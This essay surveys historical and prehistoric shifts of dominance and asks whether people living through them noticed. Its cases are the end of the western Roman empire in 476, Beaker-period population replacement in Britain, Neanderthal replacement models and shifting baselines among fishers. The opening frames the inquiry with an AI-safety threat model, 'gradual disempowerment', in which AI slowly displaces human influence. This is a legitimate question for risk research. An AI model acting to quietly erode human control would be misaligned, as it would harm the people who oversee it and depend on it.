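# Gradual shifts of dominance that go unnoticed by the people living through them

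## What it means for a change of dominance to go unnoticed

A society can change hands slowly, without a conquest or revolution that everybody alive at the time would notice. Generals have come to control the emperors they served, and trading companies have ended up governing the countries where they traded. Some of these changes took generations, and later writers have often claimed that the people living through them did not notice. Some AI researchers now argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden seizure of power. They call this hypothesis gradual disempowerment, and it is worrying partly because it might happen without anybody noticing. How seriously to take that possibility depends partly on whether anything similar has happened before.

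Here, a party is dominant if it usually prevails when its interests conflict with another party's, and the other party can no longer remove it or do without it. A royal favourite who always gets his way is not dominant as long as the king can dismiss him. Nor is a village's only doctor dominant if the village council overrules him whenever they disagree, even though he is hard to do without. A shift of dominance is a change in which group or kind of agent is dominant, whether or not anyone intended it. Contemporaries are the people alive during the shift.

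Formal power is the authority that law, title or custom assigns to an office. Effective power is the ability to decide what happens, whoever holds the title. Usually the same people have both. When they do not, a shift is easier to miss because the titles do not change. Augustus preserved the offices of the Roman republic, and the Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their crown long after others had begun to govern for them.

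"Noticing" is a looser word than it looks. Someone who says that contemporaries noticed a shift may mean any of four things, which an invented village with a rich family, the Harts, can illustrate:

- **The event.** "The Harts have bought the mill."
- **The trend.** "That makes five properties since my father's time."
- **The meaning**, that is, what the trend implies for who rules. "The council no longer decides anything the Harts dislike."
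- **The irreversibility.** "We couldn't get rid of them now, because nobody else can grind our grain or lend us seed."

A villager can know about every purchase a family makes without working out how much it owns in total. Another can complain for years about the family's influence and still assume that the council could stop the family if it wanted to. The claim that nobody noticed is therefore surprising if it means that people missed the events, but much weaker if it means that they could not tell when the last chance to reverse the change had passed.

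### Why "nobody noticed" is hard to test

Silence in the surviving sources cannot prove that nobody noticed a change of dominance, because most of what people wrote is lost and most of what they said they never wrote down. A single surviving letter can refute the claim. Italy at the end of the fifth century is an example. The Roman senator Symmachus wrote a history of Rome in seven books, and his contemporary Cassiodorus wrote a history of the Goths, but both works are lost. In the 1960s the historian Marinus Wes used a reconstruction of Symmachus's history to describe what Roman senators had felt about the end of their empire, and many reviewers welcomed the result. Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, refuted the reconstruction, which assumed that a later writer, Jordanes, had copied Symmachus wholesale. Jordanes refers to Symmachus's history only once. In the East, a fire in Constantinople in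 475 or 476 destroyed a library of 120,000 books, according to Bury (1923), in *History of the Later Roman Empire*.

Most surviving accounts come from senators, bishops and officials, who experienced a change of rulers differently from other people. The great senatorial families of Italy went on holding consulships and prefectures under the barbarian king who took over in 476. He settled his soldiers on a share of their land, though Bury doubts that he did this everywhere, given how loyally the landowners worked with him. These families had less reason than most to write that their world had ended, and the people who farmed their estates left no histories.

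Some literate people could not write safely. Theoderic, the Gothic king who ruled Italy after 493, executed the senator Symmachus in 525, and a senator who stayed silent under him may simply have been cautious.

Hindsight misleads by making a turning point look so obvious that contemporaries seem blind for having missed it. The philosopher Arthur Danto gave the classic analysis of this in the 1960s. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything the moment it happens. In 1618 the Chronicler can record that rebels in Prague have thrown the emperor's officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War has begun, because nobody can yet know that the war will last thirty years. Histories are full of what Danto called narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to later ones. "The last western Roman emperor lost his throne in 476" is one, since "last" is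 a statement about all the years that followed.

Contemporaries may lack such a description for two reasons, which the recent philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* distinguishes. Sometimes the outcome is not yet settled, as in 1618. At other times the facts are available, but people lack the concept they need to describe them. In 1831, Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley without noticing the scored rocks and moraines around him, because he had not yet learned to recognize the work of glaciers. He later thought these signs as plain as the ruins of a burnt house. The paper argues more broadly that neither difficulty is unique to history. When an animal population splits in two, for instance, no biologist can say on the day whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what the descendants do.

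Contemporaries who failed to report a shift of dominance missed nothing if the outcome was still open. They did miss something if the facts were in place and they lacked only the concept, and a better concept would have helped them. Sometimes people have both the facts and the concept and don't look.

Danto's argument does not settle how badly contemporaries do in practice. Risi and Sharma, with three co-authors, tried to measure this in *Predicting history* (2019). They took 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979 and used secrecy labels, urgency markings and similar handling instructions to score how important each had seemed at the time. They compared the scores with the 1,723 cables that government historians chose decades later for the official record of US foreign policy. Contemporaries did well on prominent events. Of the ten cables with the highest scores,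 eight concerned matters such as the Iranian Revolution and the second arms limitation treaty with the Soviet Union. Across all the cables, they did poorly. At its best setting, the contemporary score identified 17 of the 168 cables that historians chose from 1979 and flagged 753 others that they passed over. A machine-learning model that also used the text of the cables, and had learned from the historians' choices for earlier years, identified 27 and wrongly flagged 173. Among the cables the model rated least likely to matter was an unclassified administrative message about the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, which historians now read as part of the history of gay rights.

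The study has limits. Two historians of the period assigned the weights behind the importance score by hand, and an official selection only approximates what matters in hindsight. The study also tests single messages, so it cannot show whether diplomats saw trends. Still, the pattern of errors suggests how a gradual shift of dominance could go unnoticed. People at the time overrated much that was urgent and secret and passed over things that looked routine, and such a shift consists largely of things that look routine.

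### The western empire in 476

The Western Roman Empire is the standard example of an empire that ended without anyone remarking on it. Textbooks date its end to AD 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the boy emperor Romulus, nicknamed Augustulus, "the little Augustus". This made so little impression because of what had happened in the previous twenty years.

The empire had had two courts since 395, one in Constantinople and one in Italy. In 454 the western emperor Valentinian III killed his best general, Aetius, and in March 455 Aetius's supporters killed Valentinian. What followed, with dates from Croke, was this:

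| Western emperor | Reign | How it ended | Gap before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petronius Maximus | March to 31 May 455 | A Roman mob killed him | Nearly six weeks |
| Avitus | 9 July 455 to 18 October 456 | Majorian and Ricimer deposed him | Five and a half months |
| Majorian | 1 April 457 to 2 August 461 | Ricimer had him beheaded | Three and a half months |
| Libius Severus | 19 November 461 to 14 November 465 | Ricimer had him murdered | Seventeen months |
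| Anthemius | 12 April 467 to 11 July 472 | Ricimer's troops captured him in Rome | None; Ricimer had already named Olybrius |
| Olybrius | April to 2 November 472 | He died of dropsy | Four months |
| Glycerius | 3 March 473 to June 474 | Nepos deposed him | None |
| Julius Nepos | 24 June 474 to 28 August 475 | He fled from his general Orestes | Two months |
| Romulus Augustulus | 31 October 475 to September 476 | Odoacer deposed him | No successor |

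That makes nine emperors in under twenty-two years, with gaps totalling more than two and a half years. The court in Constantinople refused to recognise several of the nine at all.

Ricimer, who recurs in the table, was a Roman general of barbarian descent. He never took the throne. The eastern emperor Leo gave him the rank of patrician, and from 456 until his death in 472 Ricimer decided who would be emperor and for how long. He helped to bring down Avitus, destroyed Majorian, persuaded the senate to elect Severus, and married Anthemius's daughter, then went to war with her father. This looks like dominance by the definition above, because Ricimer prevailed in all of these conflicts and no emperor managed to remove him. His position passed to his nephew Gundobad and then to Orestes, who put his own son Romulus on the throne.

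Orestes's fate suggests, though, that even the generals held power only while the army supported them. The army in Italy by then consisted almost entirely of Germanic soldiers, and in 476 they asked for a third of the land to settle on. When Orestes refused, they proclaimed Odoacer, one of his officers, king and killed Orestes on 28 August. If any single party could not be overruled or done without, it was probably this army rather than its commander.

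Odoacer spared the boy Romulus and arranged for a delegation of senators to take the imperial robes and insignia to Constantinople. The senators told the emperor Zeno that the West no longer needed its own emperor, since one was enough for both halves, and asked him to make Odoacer a patrician and let him govern Italy. They spoke in Romulus's name, which made his deposition look like an abdication. According to *Zu den Grundlagen von Odoakers Herrschaft*, a German study of the legal basis of Odoacer's rule, the senate acted under pressure from Odoacer, so its message is poor evidence of what senators privately thought.

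Zeno had just recovered his own throne from a usurper, and at about the same time he received messengers from Nepos, who was living in exile in Dalmatia and wanted an army. Zeno told the senators that they had received two emperors from the East, had killed one and driven out the other, and should now take Nepos back. He also sent Odoacer the requested title. Odoacer did not let Nepos return, but he minted coins in Nepos's name, and Nepos legally remained the western emperor until two of his retainers murdered him in 480.

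Croke finds no western contemporary who comments on the significance of all this. He explains that nobody could tell this would not be one more gap between emperors, which the table makes convincing. After Severus died, Italy had waited seventeen months before an emperor arrived from Constantinople, and a senator in the first weeks of 478 had waited no longer than that.

Bury went further and wrote that "No Empire fell in A.D. 476". In law there was one Roman Empire, which sometimes had two emperors and sometimes one, and Odoacer held the same position that Ricimer had held in the intervals between puppet emperors. This is correct as a description of formal power, but Bury still thought that something had changed. He grouped 476 with 418, when the Goths received land in Aquitaine, and 435, when the Vandals received land in Africa, as stages of a process that had now reached Italy.

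An anonymous chronicler who probably lived in Italy in the sixth century describes the deposition of the last emperor without remarking that anything had ended. In his account, which *The Anonymus Valesianus II Full Translation* gives in English, Odoacer enters Ravenna, deposes Romulus Augustulus, takes pity on his youth and good looks, grants him a pension of six thousand gold coins and sends him to live with his relatives in Campania. The chronicler also gives Romulus a reign of ten years, though it lasted about ten months. He was more interested in how Theoderic treated the Catholic Church, which he writes about at length and with feeling.

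The earliest surviving work to state definitely that the western empire had ended is a chronicle by Marcellinus, a Latin-speaking official from the Balkans. He wrote it in Constantinople in about 518 or 519, some forty-two years after the event. Under the year 476 he notes that the western empire, which Augustus had begun to rule, perished with Augustulus, and that Gothic kings held Rome from then on. Croke thinks that another easterner, Eustathius of Epiphaneia, may have written much the same up to fifteen years earlier, in a now lost work that later historians used. Croke traces the idea to the local records of Constantinople, where people watched the West from outside and had lists of emperors with a blank at the end.

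Even writers looking back have not agreed on when the western empire fell. Marcellinus writes in another entry that it fell with Aetius in 454. The Byzantine chronicler Theophanes, working from older sources, gives a version in which there was no real emperor after 465, because Ricimer ruled. Bury points out that 480 is the better date if the test is the last lawful emperor. Grablevsky, in *When Did the Roman Empire Fall?*, argues for 468, when a huge joint expedition to win back Africa from the Vandals failed, ending the last good chance of recovery. These dates span twenty-six years, so it seems unfair to blame people in September 476 for not recognising a moment that later writers, with hindsight, have not been able to date.

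Croke thinks it would be rash to suppose that nobody in Italy ever said that their empire had in practice ended with Romulus. He shows only that no such statement has survived.

### What contemporaries did see

The historian Arnaldo Momigliano titled his 1973 article on the year 476 "La caduta senza rumore di un impero", the noiseless fall of an empire. The phrase suits that year's deposition of the western emperor Romulus Augustulus well, but not the turbulent century around it.

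Ammianus, a conservative historian of the late fourth century, already wrote that Rome was sliding into old age. When the Goths under Alaric sacked the city in 410, the scholar and priest Jerome wrote in horror that "The City which had taken the whole world was itself taken", in the translation that Grablevsky quotes. Augustine began *The City of God* as a reply to pagans who blamed the disaster on Christianity. People argued in public about what was happening to Rome and whose fault it was, but the events that drew their attention were a poor guide to where effective power was going. The sack of 410 changed little politically. Within a decade the Goths responsible were settled in southern Gaul as allies of the empire, and in 451 they helped to defeat Attila.

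Those in charge saw the decline as well and spent enormous sums trying to stop it. Majorian campaigned through Gaul and Spain for years, and Leo paid for most of the expedition of 468. The historian Guy Halsall writes that the western empire "went down kicking, gouging and screaming", a line Devereaux (2022) quotes in *Rome*, in a survey of the modern debate. Many medievalists, following Peter Brown, stress how much of Roman culture and government carried on after 476. Devereaux estimates that most ancient historians now think there was a real and severe collapse, and archaeology and economic history have shifted the debate their way. If life had simply carried on, people would have had little to notice. Halsall also argues, as Devereaux reports it, that the men who pulled the western empire apart were mostly insiders who wanted a better place within it and could not imagine that the system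 itself would end. This may explain more about what went unnoticed, since these men could see each struggle for power while taking the system for granted.

The event of 476 was no secret, since senators, two rival emperors and an army all dealt with it within months. Educated Romans had also been lamenting the trend for a hundred years. But people recognized the meaning of the event only in part. Everyone who mattered knew who governed Italy, and the senate explicitly asked Zeno to put Odoacer in charge. Yet no surviving western writer of the time states that Italy had stopped being part of a Roman empire. That remained arguable for decades. Under Theoderic, some senators could still call their Gothic king "Augustus" in an official inscription, and Croke thinks the matter became plain only in the 530s.

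Contemporaries clearly did not see that the change was irreversible, and Danto's point applies fully here, because that fact did not yet exist for them to see. Nepos was alive and had a claim to the western throne. In 489 Zeno sent Theoderic to overthrow Odoacer, on the understanding that Theoderic would hold Italy only until the emperor could come himself. The eastern empire eventually removed the Goths and brought Italy back under imperial rule, though it did not restore a separate western throne. A senator who said in 476 that Constantinople would never send another emperor to Italy would have been right, but he could only have been guessing.

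## Changes slower than a human life: the prehistoric cases

The reigns of the last western Roman emperors spanned about twenty years, so a senator who lived to fifty could have watched the whole change. Some prehistoric changes took far longer. In Britain, newcomers and their descendants replaced most of the earlier population over perhaps ten or more generations, and modern humans replaced the Neanderthals over hundreds.

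A slow change may go unnoticed because people can see a trend only by comparing two moments far enough apart for the difference to stand out from ordinary ups and downs. A villager can compare the present with her own childhood, and perhaps with what her grandmother told her, which covers a century at most. If the change takes four hundred years, she can compare across no more than a quarter of it, and in any single year a bad harvest will matter more to her village than the trend does. Her children will then treat the village they grow up in as normal, a habit that psychologists have studied in experiments.

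Prehistoric cases can test this argument only indirectly. The people involved left no writing, so we can infer that they failed to notice only from how much could have changed within one lifetime. Most of the evidence is also genetic, and DNA can show whose descendants came to populate an area but not which group was dominant there.

### Britain after 2450 BC

Around 2450 BC, some people in Britain began to bury their dead singly, with bell-shaped pots, archery equipment and objects of copper and gold. Archaeologists call this set of objects and customs the Beaker complex. For decades they argued whether migrants had brought it or locals had copied a continental fashion.

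For Britain, ancient DNA settled most of that argument. In *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (2018), Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported DNA from 400 prehistoric Europeans. Their British sample had 51 people from before the first beakers, 37 from Beaker graves and 67 from later. They estimated how much of each British genome came from the earlier British farmers and how much from the newcomers, using people buried at Oostwoud in the Netherlands to represent the newcomers. By the Middle Bronze Age, after about 1500 BC, at least 90% of British ancestry was continental, give or take two points. The male line changed just as sharply. None of the 33 earlier men carried a type of Y chromosome called R1b, but more than 90% of the 52 later men did. New maternal lineages also appeared, so women had crossed the Channel too.

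The team estimated that the replacement took "a few hundred years", which is too vague to show what one person could have seen. Booth, Brück and colleagues (2021) re-examined the detailed tables behind the 2018 paper in *Tales from the Supplementary Information*. About two-thirds of the people in the tables who dated from between 2450 and 2000 BC had at most 5% of their ancestry from the earlier British population. But five had between 20% and 40%, roughly what a person would inherit from one grandparent of mostly older descent. The latest of these five was a woman from Kent who died between 2131 and 1890 BC, at least three centuries after the first Beaker burials. Booth and colleagues infer that communities of mainly older descent survived until shortly before her time and only occasionally married into the families whose graves archaeologists have sampled.

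They then estimated how long this lasted. Radiocarbon dating gives a range of likely dates for each skeleton, so they used a statistical program, OxCal, to combine the ranges. They sorted the burials into an earlier phase, when people had either very little older ancestry or a lot of it, and a later phase, when the differences had largely evened out. The first phase began between 2387 and 2278 BC, and the evening-out was complete between 1980 and 1869 BC. The interval is 311 to 472 years with 95% probability, or 10 to 16 generations.

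This interval is the time it took for ancestry to become uniform. The newcomers could have begun to outnumber the older inhabitants much earlier, and the model does not date that crossover.

The graves are also a skewed sample. Before the newcomers arrived, cremation was the most common funeral rite that archaeologists can recognise in Britain. When Booth and colleagues wrote, nobody had recovered usable genome-wide data from cremated bone. Some people kept cremating their dead throughout the Beaker period. If they were mostly descendants of the older population, geneticists have missed many of those descendants while counting the newcomers. A few families also make up much of the sample. Of 21 sampled burials in Wiltshire, 12 were close relatives of one another, as were 8 of 11 at the Amesbury Down cemetery.

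*The return of the Beaker folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) gives a convincing reason to think that the replacement was not just an illusion produced by well-furnished immigrant graves. If the immigrants had been a small, conspicuous minority, their ancestry would have thinned out as they merged with everybody else, and the older British ancestry would have come back. In the figures of Booth and colleagues, that older ancestry rose only slightly, from an average of 6% in the earlier burials to 12% in the later ones. So the missing cremations make the timing of the replacement uncertain but cast little doubt on the outcome.

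### Colonists or drift

Armit and Reich offer two hypotheses about how it happened. Both start from the fact that much of the newcomers' ancestry came from herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea, whose descendants had been spreading west since about 3000 BC.

Under the first, Beaker Colonisation, migrants brought the new ancestry and customs to Britain together, between about 2450 and 2100 BC or perhaps much faster. Under the second, Steppe Drift, people with steppe ancestry trickled into Britain over a longer period, from as early as 2700 BC to as late as 2000 BC, while the Beaker fashion spread separately from Iberia. The two processes would then look like a single event only because the new burials are the first that archaeologists can easily find and sample.

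Skeletons from between about 2600 and 2200 BC could show whether the change came through colonisation or drift. If it was colonisation, people who followed Beaker burial customs should have steppe ancestry and others should have none. Some people who lived before the beakers or kept to the older way of life should also have it if the cause was drift. Few such skeletons exist, because people of the time burned their dead or left the bodies exposed.

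The two hypotheses differ in how aware people would have been of the change. Armit and Reich ask whether the migrants were "conscious of their part in a cultural (and genetic) takeover". Colonists who imposed their customs on an established population would have known what they were doing, and so would that population, but families who arrived a few at a time over several centuries might not have realized they were part of a takeover.

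Some of the archaeology fits a quiet process. There are no mass graves or battle sites from these centuries and no rise in violent injuries. People also kept building monuments in the old places. They raised the huge mound of Silbury Hill between about 2470 and 2350 BC, just as the first Beaker groups were arriving, and recut the main ditch at Stonehenge. But the lack of fighting could also mean that newcomers settled on land that hardly anyone was using. Finds of burnt grain suggest that very little farming went on in Britain between about 2900 and 2450 BC, and the population may have been small and scattered.

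The newest genetic work points towards a more abrupt change. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, traced the migrants to the wetlands and river valleys around the lower Rhine and Meuse. The earlier inhabitants of that region had an unusually large share of hunter-gatherer ancestry, which helps identify their descendants. The main group of 28 British Beaker burials has the same proportion of this ancestry as Beaker burials in the Netherlands, and the researchers could account for the British group's ancestry without any contribution from British farmers. They estimate that the local British share of ancestry was at most 8% by the Early Bronze Age, and possibly zero.

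They also address the cremation problem by pointing to the lower Rhine and Meuse region, where people had rarely cremated their dead and the turnover was still 82% to 87%. The researchers conclude that the local genetic legacy "collapsed relatively rapidly" in both places, but they do not say how many years that means. Their last Dutch samples from before the change and their first from after it may be several centuries apart, and they accept that the change there could have been gradual. A University of Huddersfield press notice, *Study uncovers mysterious origins of ancient migrants who replaced Stonehenge builders* (2026), says the newcomers replaced the locals "within a century", but the main text of the paper gives no such figure.

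In *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026) sequenced DNA from 30 people at 12 sites in southwestern England. Everyone sampled from before 3100 BC was genetically similar to earlier farmers, and everyone from after about 2550 BC had steppe ancestry. The researchers had no samples from the centuries between, so they could not observe the change directly. They add that data from elsewhere in Britain show no clear sign that groups without steppe ancestry survived for long in significant numbers.

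One of their burials bears on the drift hypothesis. A woman with steppe ancestry was buried at Sale's Lot in Gloucestershire with a beaker and a fragment of copper. She died between 2622 and 2467 BC, which is very early for a Beaker burial. Her community may simply have been among the first. Or people may have kept her remains for generations before burying them with newer objects, as others did at a site in Dorset. In that case she died well before anyone put a beaker in her grave, which would roughly fit the drift hypothesis, though a single skeleton cannot settle the matter.

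The scale of the replacement looks well established, but its speed still looks uncertain. Booth and colleagues' case for a long coexistence depends on a handful of people with unusual ancestry, and the 2026 results make it more plausible that some of them got that ancestry on the continent.

### What a villager could have seen

Suppose the slower dating is right, and the older ancestry fell from 100% to 10% by the same proportion in every generation. If the fall took ten generations, each generation lost about 21% of what was left, because 0.79 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.1. If it took sixteen, each lost about 13%.

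| Generations since the start | Older ancestry left, if the fall took 10 generations | Older ancestry left, if it took 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 87% |
| 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 32% | 49% |
| 8 | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 16 | Under 10% | 10% |

These figures support the idea of an unnoticed change less well than "three or four centuries" suggests. A generation here is about thirty years, so somebody who reached sixty had lived through two of them. At the faster rate, the older share would have dropped from 100% to 63% in the lifetime of a person born at the start, and from 16% to 10% in the lifetime of somebody who lived through the last two generations. The people best placed to notice therefore lived early on, when most of the change was still to come. If the press notice is right and the change took a century, the older share fell by more than half each generation,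 and it is hard to imagine anyone missing that.

The constant rate is only an illustration. In the sampled burials, the share of older ancestry starts very low and ends slightly higher, so they show no steady decline. If there was a slow decline, it happened among people whose remains geneticists have not been able to test.

Nor could a villager see percentages of ancestry, only people coming and going for many reasons. In a village of a hundred where the average life lasted thirty years, about three people died and three were born every year. Even at the start, the decline in the table amounts to one person in such a village every year or two. It would have shown up as a slight bias in whose children replaced the dead. Booth and colleagues suggest that families with steppe ancestry may simply have had slightly more children who survived to have their own, and such a small difference adds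 up over generations. Mixed marriages would have hidden the decline further, because older ancestry can shrink from grandparent to grandchild without any family leaving or dying out.

Anyone who lived near an early Beaker settlement in Britain must have known that foreigners had moved in. *The Beaker phenomenon* reports that gene variants for lighter skin and eyes became much more common there after the newcomers arrived, so the two populations probably looked different. They also buried their dead differently, at least at first. The change may have become less obvious with time, however, because most of the "newcomers" a villager met had probably been born in Britain too. Chemical traces in teeth, which can show where a person grew up, have revealed only a few people who had crossed the Channel themselves.

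The groups did not stay separate either. From about 2100 BC they seem to have intermarried more often, and within a few generations ancestry had evened out. People can notice one group displacing another only if they can still tell the two apart. By 1900 BC that may have been impossible in much of Britain, and people alive then would have had no reason to think of themselves as winners or losers.

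Bronze Age people knew that others had been there before them, because the old tombs were in plain view. Vuković and colleagues found three monuments where they had buried their dead among those of the earlier farmers. At Monkton-up-Wimborne in Dorset, a pit held a Neolithic woman and three children, all close relatives. More than 1,500 years after their deaths, somebody reopened it and placed an unrelated man in the middle of the site. The researchers cautiously suggest that later groups may have used such places to claim ancestors they did not have. If so, these claims would have made it harder to see that one population had replaced another.

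All this evidence concerns descent, and Booth and colleagues warn that leaving more descendants does not make a group socially or politically dominant, since family size can reflect beliefs as well as success. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* describes a substantial population replacement in Orkney, much like that on the mainland, except that the male lines of the Neolithic inhabitants persisted into the Bronze Age. Perhaps some of the old families kept their farms and their standing while the population around them changed, but genetic evidence alone cannot confirm this.

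### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Modern humans had spread across Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) reviews estimates of how long the two overlapped in Europe, which range from 5,000 or 6,000 years to 15,000. A few Neanderthals may have survived in the Urals until 34,000 years ago or later, and there are genetic signs of contact more than 200,000 years ago. Even the shortest estimate of the overlap in Europe is more than 150 generations, about ten times as long as the slowest estimate for Britain.

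Most explanations of why modern humans replaced Neanderthals assume that modern humans had some advantage, such as better tools, a wider diet or language. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether any advantage was needed. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take the empty territory instead. Neanderthals and modern humans do not interbreed in the model, and neither is better at surviving.

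The number of modern bands then rises and falls by chance. If they all die out, more will eventually arrive from Africa. Neanderthal bands have no such replacements, so given enough time, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear.

That certainty comes from the assumption that migration ran one way. Kolodny and Feldman also tried migration in both directions, and modern humans still usually won because there were more of them. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe and equal numbers of migrants each way, the Neanderthals won about one run in ten.

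The more serious test is whether chance works fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of fifty, they could reject the model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, which seems very rare. A shorter overlap would make the test harder to pass, since chance would have less time to produce the same result.

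People living through such a process would have found it hard to notice because it was slow and, even more, because for thousands of years there would have been no trend. In many of the simulated runs, the share of modern humans rises to a substantial level and falls back again, and only the last stretch looks like a steady advance.

A second version of the model arranges the bands in a chain, so that only a neighbour can take over an empty territory. With room for 100 bands, a typical territory changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals were gone, and only three or four of those changes were between the two species. With room for 500 bands, the figures were 694 and about 15. Most Neanderthals never lived near the boundary between the species, and when a neighbouring band died out, other Neanderthals usually moved in.

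Kolodny and Feldman think the two species very likely differed in fitness, and they offer the model as a baseline that other explanations have to beat. The model still includes dramatic events. Anyone nearby would have noticed the death of a band of fifty people, even if nobody could have known what larger change it was part of.

Amadei and colleagues get a similar result with a model in which no Neanderthal group has to die out, because modern humans keep joining each group and having children with its members. Each group stays the same size. At intervals, a few modern humans replace an equal number of its breeding adults, and the population mixes before the next few arrive. If newcomers make up a fraction *c* of the group each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *j* arrivals is (1 − *c*)^*j*.

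If two newcomers join every hundred breeding adults once every fifty years, the Neanderthal share halves about every 1,700 years. After about 260 arrivals, or 13,000 years, 99% of people carry only the modern version of any given gene. Amadei and colleagues find that near-complete replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years requires newcomers to make up between 0.8% and 8% of the group each time. A Neanderthal in the example above might see two strangers join her group in her lifetime. She would remember them but have no reason to think that her kind was disappearing.

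The model assumes a practically unlimited supply of modern humans, no difference in fitness and free interbreeding everywhere, and it fits some of the genetic evidence badly. If dilution was the main cause, the last Neanderthals should have had a great deal of modern human ancestry. But the genome of one who lived at Vindija, in Croatia, about 40,000 years ago has only about 2%, less than the genome of a Neanderthal who lived in the Altai mountains some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was uneven, and that anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal so late must have come from an isolated group. That is possible, but this explanation excludes the people who would be the best test of the model. The shorter estimates of the overlap in Europe are also only about half the minimum time the model requires.

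Neither model contains anything like a conflict of interests, so strictly they describe disappearance, not dominance. They do show that one population could in principle completely replace another without a plan, a decisive battle or any advantage.

### The farming frontier

Farming reached Europe from what is now western Turkey. Between about 6500 and 4000 BC, the descendants of Anatolian farmers spread over most of the continent and mixed with the hunter-gatherers they met, replacing 70% to 100% of the earlier ancestry, according to Olalde and colleagues' summary of earlier work. The usual estimate of their average speed is about a kilometre a year, a figure that goes back to radiocarbon studies by Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza in the 1970s. At that rate, a forager who heard as a child of farmers sixty kilometres away would have had them as neighbours in old age. She could hardly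 have missed their houses, animals and cleared fields, but she could not have known that farmers had been spreading this way for a thousand years and would continue to the Atlantic.

The average rate at which farming spread includes long halts. Farmers settled the fertile soils of the southern Netherlands in about 5500 BC, but people in the wetlands just to the north did not fully adopt farming until about 4200 BC. Farming reached Britain almost a thousand years later than the mainland, and Denmark more than a thousand years later than central Europe. According to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, farmers then replaced the Danish foragers very abruptly and took in few of them. About a thousand years later, people with steppe ancestry replaced those farmers just as fast. Population change in prehistory was often quick enough to notice, so the slow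 cases can't be assumed to be typical of the period.

In the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, foragers hunted and fished, took up some farming and kept about half of their hunter-gatherer ancestry for some three thousand years longer than people in most of Europe. Their farmer ancestry came mainly through women. All 43 of the men tested from the early and middle part of this period had Y chromosomes of types common among earlier hunter-gatherers, while 50 of 71 people had maternal lineages that probably came from farmers. Women from farming communities seem to have joined the foragers, and may have brought knowledge of crops and animals.

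A forager there who saw the first farmers settle on the good soils in 5500 BC might reasonably have feared that her people would soon be gone, but they lasted about another hundred generations. The change that finally overwhelmed them came after 2500 BC, with people whose ancestors had still been on the steppe a few centuries earlier. Her descendants would not have foreseen it by watching the neighbouring farmers more carefully.

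## How people judge change against a recent past

A villager in Bronze Age Britain could have seen a good deal of change in her lifetime if she compared the present with her childhood. But people often judge what is normal by what they are used to, which may cover only the last few years. The past state a person compares the present with is her baseline. If it moves along with the change, the change never looks large, however far it goes.

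### A simple model

Suppose the Harts, the rich family in the invented village, add one percentage point a year to their share of the village's land. Each year, a neighbour compares their share with its average over the previous five years. Their share in those years was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points lower than it is now, or 3 points lower on average, so they seem to her to own 3 points more than normal. The share and the average both rise by a point each year, so she still sees a rise of only 3 points after forty years, when the Harts have gained 40.

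In general, if something rises by *a* every year and people compare it with the average of the last *n* years, the departure they feel is

*a* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) / *n* = *a*(*n* + 1)/2.

This formula depends only on the speed of the change and the length of people's memory, not on the total change. A neighbour who averaged over twenty years would feel a departure of 10.5 points, which is more than 3 but far short of 40.

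If the Harts gained all 40 points at once, perhaps through a marriage, their share would seem 40 points above normal that year, 32 the next, and normal after five years. People with short memories can briefly see the full size of a sudden change, but never that of a gradual one. Whether the neighbour notices even a 3-point difference depends on how much land ordinarily changes hands. If the family's share often swings by 5 points from year to year, 3 will not stand out.

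The model makes the change in Britain look harder to notice than it did before. On the faster dating, the share of older ancestry would at first have fallen by almost 0.8 percentage points a year. Someone who remembered back sixty years would have seen a fall of 37 points, but someone who compared the present with the average of the previous five years would have seen a fall of about 2.4 points, or two or three people in a village of a hundred.

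Memory may also work differently. Perhaps people keep the baseline they formed when they were young, and it moves only because the young replace the old. The felt change then grows throughout a person's life and starts again from zero with the next generation:

| Years since the Harts began buying | Total gain in points | Gain felt against the last five years | Gain felt by someone whose baseline is year 0 | Gain felt by someone whose baseline is year 30 |
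|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 20 | – |
| 40 | 40 | 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 3 | 60 | 30 |

Many people will notice a change that takes forty years if their sense of what is normal stays the same for life, but there may be no one who notices if that sense resets every five years.

### Fishers of different ages

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called "shifting baselines" in a 1995 article about how biologists in his field assess fish stocks. He later explained in The Solutions Journal that each generation's baseline is the world as it first found it, and that people commonly ignore the baselines of earlier generations.

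Ten years after Pauly's article, researchers published a test of the idea from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. When asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant and were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

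The counts alone are weak evidence, since someone who has fished for fifty years has had more time to see species disappear. It is more telling that the young had not learned about the earlier abundance from the old, because the people who remembered it were still alive.

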